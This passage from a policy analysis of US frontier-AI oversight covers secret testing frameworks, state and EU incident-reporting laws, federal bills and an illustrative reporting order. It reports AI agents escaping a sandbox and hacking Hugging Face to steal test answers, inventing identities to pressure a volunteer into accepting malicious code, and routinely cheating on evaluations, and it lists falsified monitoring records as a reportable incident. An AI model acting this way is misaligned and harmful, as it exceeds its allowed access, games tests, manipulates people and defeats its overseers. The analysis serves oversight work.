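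He is right about speed. The framework took two months, and a formal rule on the same subject would probably have taken more than a year. The 48-hour claim is much weaker. A particular test of hacking ability may go out of date quickly, but a rule requiring companies to give the government access before release, or requiring the government to explain in writing why it wants a delay, would not. The June order already lets the NSA change its threshold without changing the framework.

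Secrecy is easiest to justify in the cryptography case. A published demand to stop work on a particular kind of encryption would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look. The pause also set defenders back less than it might seem, because users can already switch to standards that the new findings don't affect, without more research into the old ones. The secrecy was also temporary, since the NSA issued its warning within about two months of the first reported pause.

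Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If foreign companies are only about three months behind, as some estimates cited by a Reuters source suggest, a two-month pause would give up much of the American lead. That is a strong argument against stopping research indefinitely, but a weaker one against a short pause that gives banks and software makers time to change their encryption.

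Secrecy is less justified in the other cases. Officials can protect test questions, thresholds and the details of a flaw while publishing the procedure and disclosing that they made a request. For example, on the day of the August briefing, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The disclosure embarrassed the institute, but other testers could learn from it.

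The evidence for the American requests is much patchier.

| 2026 | What officials did | Companies | What the public account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Extended CAISI testing | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | An official announcement |
| Early June | Told CAISI to stop publishing | None directly | Unnamed sources |
| Late June | Asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Altman's memo, through the press, and an unnamed source |
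| 4 August | Presented the testing framework | Leading developers and Nvidia | Unnamed sources for the contents |
| 29 September | Signed the accord | Six companies | The published text |
| October and November | Asked for a pause in cryptography research | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Unnamed sources, with partial support from Altman |
| Undated | Rejected or pulled back models | Not named | An Axios report that cites no source |

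The lack of a record also removes the usual ways to correct a mistake. Officials who ask in private don't have to give reasons, and the June order, by its terms, creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, and its customers and competitors may not know about the request. If the NSA misjudged a model, only the NSA and the developer could find out, and the developer would have to consider how a public complaint might affect its next review.

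People with very different views of regulation objected to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules on AI, wrote of the August framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, wanted a civilian agency to do the work so that people could see and question it.

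### Smaller and open-weight developers

These arrangements depend on personal contact, which favours companies that officials already know. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that those not invited had to rely on leaks. Outsiders did not know who was on the list of trusted partners or whether it would include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

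Developers of less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, which would spare them a 30-day wait and the expense of a secure facility. They may still lose business if customers treat a government review as a seal of approval, as some smaller laboratories told Nolan they feared.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, however capable they are. According to Axios's sources, the framework states that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. The exclusion fits the administration's aim of having the world adopt American open models, which Cairncross promoted publicly on the day of the briefing. The Daily Signal (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Some developers didn't know whether they could volunteer a model in the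 meantime.

Early testing matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The argument for exempting open-weight models is that most of them trail the leading closed ones, so defenders have usually had some months to prepare before an open model gains a dangerous ability. That argument weakens as the gap narrows. Nolan reports that Washington worries most about open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

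A private request is unlikely to work on those companies, but CAISI can test their open models without consent because anyone can download them. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Its findings could influence a Chinese developer's American customers even if the developer ignored the findings. The June instruction to stop publishing therefore took away one of the few tools that worked on open-weight developers, including foreign ones.

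The June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. A repair stops every model from exploiting the flaw, whether the model is open or closed, American or Chinese, and whatever its developer does. The benefit depends on how quickly hospitals, small banks and local utilities install the repairs, and many of them have few staff to do it.

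## Could a standing reporting order work for frontier AI?

Officials who review frontier models in private depend on what a few companies choose to tell them. An alternative is a lasting duty to report what goes wrong, like the one NHTSA's crash order places on named companies. The federal government has tried once to require regular reports from AI developers, but the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

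### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the largest AI models they were training. He relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets officials question companies. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, ran a pilot survey in January 2024.

That September, BIS proposed a rule to make the reports permanent. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and on computing clusters above a set speed, including their plans for the next six months. BIS wanted to know what companies were developing, how they protected it, and what their tests for dangerous abilities had found, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce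 Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024).

These reports covered plans and test results, not accidents. A developer whose model broke out of a test would have had no special duty to tell BIS before the next quarterly report, if then. In Omaar (2024), *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also objected to basing the duty on computing power. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

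President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after BIS published the proposal, and BIS never issued a final rule. The duty was easy to remove because it rested on one president's instruction, which a successor could revoke with a signature and no public notice or hearing. A final rule would have been harder to repeal, although Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority vote if the president agrees. Section 705 is still in force, so another president could restart the survey just as quickly.

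NHTSA's crash order met similar hostility that winter and survived. The order rested on a statute that gives NHTSA the power directly, but the agency could still have withdrawn it. Publication may have mattered more than the statute. NHTSA released crash data every month, which gave consumer groups and state officials a reason to defend the order. BIS kept its survey answers confidential, so few people outside government could have noticed if they stopped.

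### What companies must report now

With no federal duty, the main reporting laws come from the states and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
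|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Largely as in California | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | The same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
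| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; police or another public safety authority in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

A Californian report can be very short. According to Goodwin (2025), it needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish anonymised totals each year, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

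California puts extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only they face its civil penalties. New York also charges its large developers a share of the new office's costs and requires them to file a disclosure statement every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The EU's deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it.

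Until August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, could only ask companies for information. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Its power to demand information, in *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, works much like the FTC's 6(b) orders, except that the AI Office can combine a demand with a continuing duty to report incidents. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to late 2027 and 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but not these powers.

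No incident report filed under the Californian or European law had become public by early December 2026. Mission Local reported that in August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, doubted whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

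*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that SB 53 arguably did not require a report of the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

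Each of those conditions is debatable here. The agents may simply have used every available means to finish their task, which is not obviously deception. The evaluation was meant to bring out hacking, but not an attack on a real company. Stealing test answers also falls far short of causing mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company has to settle such questions before it knows whether to report, although officials need the report to settle them. California's emergency office later told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

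Outsiders therefore learned what OpenAI chose to release. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems.

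State officials then turned to compulsory tools. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around 1 October and sued the company on 16 November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can obtain far more information than a one-paragraph incident report provides, but this one started four months after the break-in and covers only one company.

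OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law. The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements, according to Fortune (2026).

### Federal proposals

Curi found in September that the White House's unpublished testing framework contains no process for reporting incidents publicly. The accord that companies signed later that month does not require public reporting either, but two bills in the House would.

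The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, is closer to the crash order. Commerce would set thresholds and designate the developers that could threaten national security or public safety. Developers would have to report an event to Commerce within seven days of learning of it and update the report as they learned more. The maximum fine would be $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

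Moran's bill covers near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious. It also covers behaviour that suggests a model is trying to deceive its evaluators or get around its safeguards, unless an evaluation was designed to produce it. The July break-in would probably have been reportable. But METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a literal reading of the bill could overwhelm Commerce with reports of ordinary test-taking.

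Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It would make developers report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce official within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, which would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports instead.

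The bill would also limit emergency action against a model. Commerce would have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, its orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could get an expedited hearing and go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But the limits apply only to orders made on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Commerce could still argue that they don't cover an export-control letter.

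Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, including one that would require incident reports, but that none had reached the floor. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. No federal override had become law by early December.

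Researchers have mostly used other industries as models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and argues for a compulsory system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also draws on safety-critical industries such as aviation and health care. The crash order has one practical advantage over these models, because NHTSA set it up quickly for a technology whose makers it did not license.

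### For and against

The best argument for a standing order is that, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that voluntarily describes its accidents attracts more scrutiny than a rival that keeps quiet. Requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage. It also lets one office connect accidents that look isolated, as NHTSA did with four Tesla crashes in poor visibility. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar break-ins within months of each other, and each had reason to treat its own as a one-off.

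Supporters of light regulation can accept mandatory reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make a related case for SB 53, arguing that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad policy, so they should first collect evidence about the risks. Europe's law adds a more awkward argument, because American companies may have to tell the EU about a serious incident that no law requires them to report to the US federal government.

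The most serious objection is that nobody has a workable definition of an AI incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents were reportable, even though cyberattacks are better understood than AI incidents. Under a vague duty, companies can either flood the agency with reports or decide for themselves that nothing qualifies.

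A reporting requirement can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If companies must report only the incidents they know about, a developer that keeps poor logs has little to report, as has happened with carmakers' crash counts. Stored reports would be valuable to foreign intelligence services, since some would describe working attacks. And when only a few companies have serious incidents, regulators may learn more by investigating each one than by collecting forms.

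Whether a reporting order is worth having depends on the definition problem. The discouragement and secrecy problems also matter, but an agency can reduce both through the order's terms.

### An illustrative order

An administration or Congress that wanted to adapt the crash order to frontier AI could use terms like those below. They are illustrative, except for elements credited to an existing law, bill or proposal.

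| Element | Illustrative term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A statute letting Commerce demand reports | Moran's bill |
| Recipients | Named developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations, or with comparable abilities in CAISI's tests | Naming from the crash order; computing threshold from SB 53; ability test is an illustration |
| Incident | Four events that leave a record | Illustration, drawing on Arnold and Llerena |
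| Deadline | 24 hours if harm is continuing; otherwise a short notice in 5 days and a full report in 30 | 24 hours adapted from SB 53; 5 days from the crash order; 30 days is an illustration |
| Measure of use | Agent hours and outside actions, every quarter | Illustration |
| Confidentiality | Publish the company, date and type of event; withhold technical details until repairs are done | Adapted from the crash order |
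| Expiry | Three years | Illustration, matching the usual paperwork clearance |

An administration could act without Congress by reviving the section 705 survey, but its successor could end it in a day. The FTC could require regular reports from AI companies now, because its power under section 6(b) covers annual as well as special reports. However, its expertise is in business conduct, and it also decides whether to sue the companies that would be reporting to it. A statute would take longer but be much harder to undo, and it could exempt the order from paperwork clearance.

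Naming companies in the order makes it clear who has to report, and CAISI's tests would help officials notice newcomers. The computing threshold covers a company while it is still training a model, and the ability test covers a model that reached similar performance with less computing.

**Incidents.** Crash reporting works because airbags fire and tow trucks arrive. An AI order needs events that somebody can date from a log without first deciding what the model intended:

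- a model, or an agent built on it, uses a computer, account or network that nobody authorised it to use
- someone, or a model, copies the weights without permission or comes close to doing so
- a model switches off or falsifies the records that its developer uses to monitor it
- the developer withdraws or restricts a model because of a safety problem

The order would not require a report when a model does what an evaluation was designed to test, as long as the effects stay inside the test environment. OpenAI's break-in meets the first criterion however one interprets the agents' motives. Following Arnold and Llerena's suggestion, this list treats loss of control and deception as sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report.

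The order also needs an equivalent of NHTSA's 30-second window. An agent can leave a program running that does damage after the agent has stopped, so an event should count if the agent's earlier actions caused it. The last item on the list, the withdrawal of a model, might lead a company to delay withdrawing one to avoid the report. The agency could discourage this by counting a prompt withdrawal in the company's favour.

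NHTSA found that it gained little from a one-day deadline. A brief initial notice leaves engineers free to contain the problem, and the full report can then answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena found unanswered in July, such as how the company detected the breach, how long that took, and whether there had been warnings.

Car use can be measured in miles, but AI use has no obvious equivalent. Hours of agent activity are easy to record but can mislead. Suppose a company's agents run for 10 million hours in a quarter, take 100 actions an hour on outside systems, and cause five incidents. In the next quarter, a faster model takes 300 actions an hour over the same number of hours and causes 15 incidents. The incident rate per hour has tripled, but the rate per action is unchanged.

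| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | 10 million | 10 million |
| Outside actions | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Incidents | 5 | 15 |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per billion actions | 5 | 5 |

If an AI system takes three times as many actions per hour and its incident rate per action stays the same, its incident rate per hour triples. Officials need both rates, because users want to know how risky each task is, while the public cares about the total. Companies would report internal and customer use separately, since their own staff often use stronger models with fewer safeguards.

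These rates still depend on how many incidents a company detects. California and New York both let the public report incidents, and victims' reports can help check this. If victims report 20 break-ins that investigators trace to one company's agents, and the company had independently reported 12 of them, it probably detects about 60% of such break-ins. None of this works well for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how other people use them.

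Readers will learn little from California's anonymised totals if only a handful of companies report. Moran's bill goes further and exempts reports from public records laws. It also bars governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case, although they could still act to prevent a danger to the public and sue on evidence obtained elsewhere. Barring the use of reports as evidence would probably make companies more candid, but barring their use in regulation seems excessive, because learning what to regulate is a main reason to collect them.

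An order that expires after three years would give officials time to see patterns and guard against the stale defaults that Cortez found at FDA. But it would also let opponents end the order by doing nothing. To reduce that risk, the agency could be required to publish, after two years, how many reports it received and what it did with them, and then either propose a rule or explain why the order should lapse.

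### What reporting costs a small developer

Suppose that complying with the order costs every developer, whatever its size, $2 million a year for engineers, lawyers and on-call staff. Suppose also that the industry has four large laboratories, three medium-sized ones and five start-ups. These figures are invented.

| Developer | Number | Annual revenue each | Reporting cost as share of revenue | Incidents each per year |
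|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | $20 billion | 0.01% | 30 |
| Medium | 3 | $800 million | 0.25% | 10 |
| Start-up | 5 | $20 million | 10% | 6 |

As a share of revenue, the same duty costs a start-up 1,000 times as much as it costs a large laboratory. A large company can therefore support strict reporting rules at almost no cost to itself, knowing that they will hurt smaller rivals more. OpenAI's request to California may have been sincere, but legislators should take this difference into account when they consider it.

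A size threshold removes the burden on start-ups and loses their reports.

| Revenue threshold | Companies covered | Incidents covered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 180 (100%) | $24 million |
| $500 million | 7 | 150 (83%) | $14 million |
| $5 billion | 4 | 120 (67%) | $8 million |

Each reported incident costs about $67,000 when it comes from a large laboratory and about $333,000 when it comes from a start-up. These figures support the $500 million revenue threshold if small companies' incidents are no worse than anyone else's. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would fall below any revenue threshold, even while training one of the most capable models in the world. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers would also miss it, because they require substantial revenue as well as spending of at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The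 Act's basic duty to report critical safety incidents would still cover such a company, as SB 53's does.

Cutting the fixed cost is better than exempting small companies entirely. A start-up could file a web form when an incident occurs, with no monthly returns and no staff on call. If each report took 20 hours at the $125 an hour that NHTSA's estimate implies, six reports a year would cost $15,000, or 0.075% of the start-up's revenue. Heavier duties, such as reporting usage figures every quarter, could apply only to companies above a revenue or spending threshold.

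Most AI start-ups build products on models from the large laboratories instead of training large models themselves, so an order addressed to developers would miss the start-ups' incidents unless the developers heard about them. Developers could require customers by contract to notify them of any reportable event, so that these incidents were reported without placing a federal duty on thousands of small companies.
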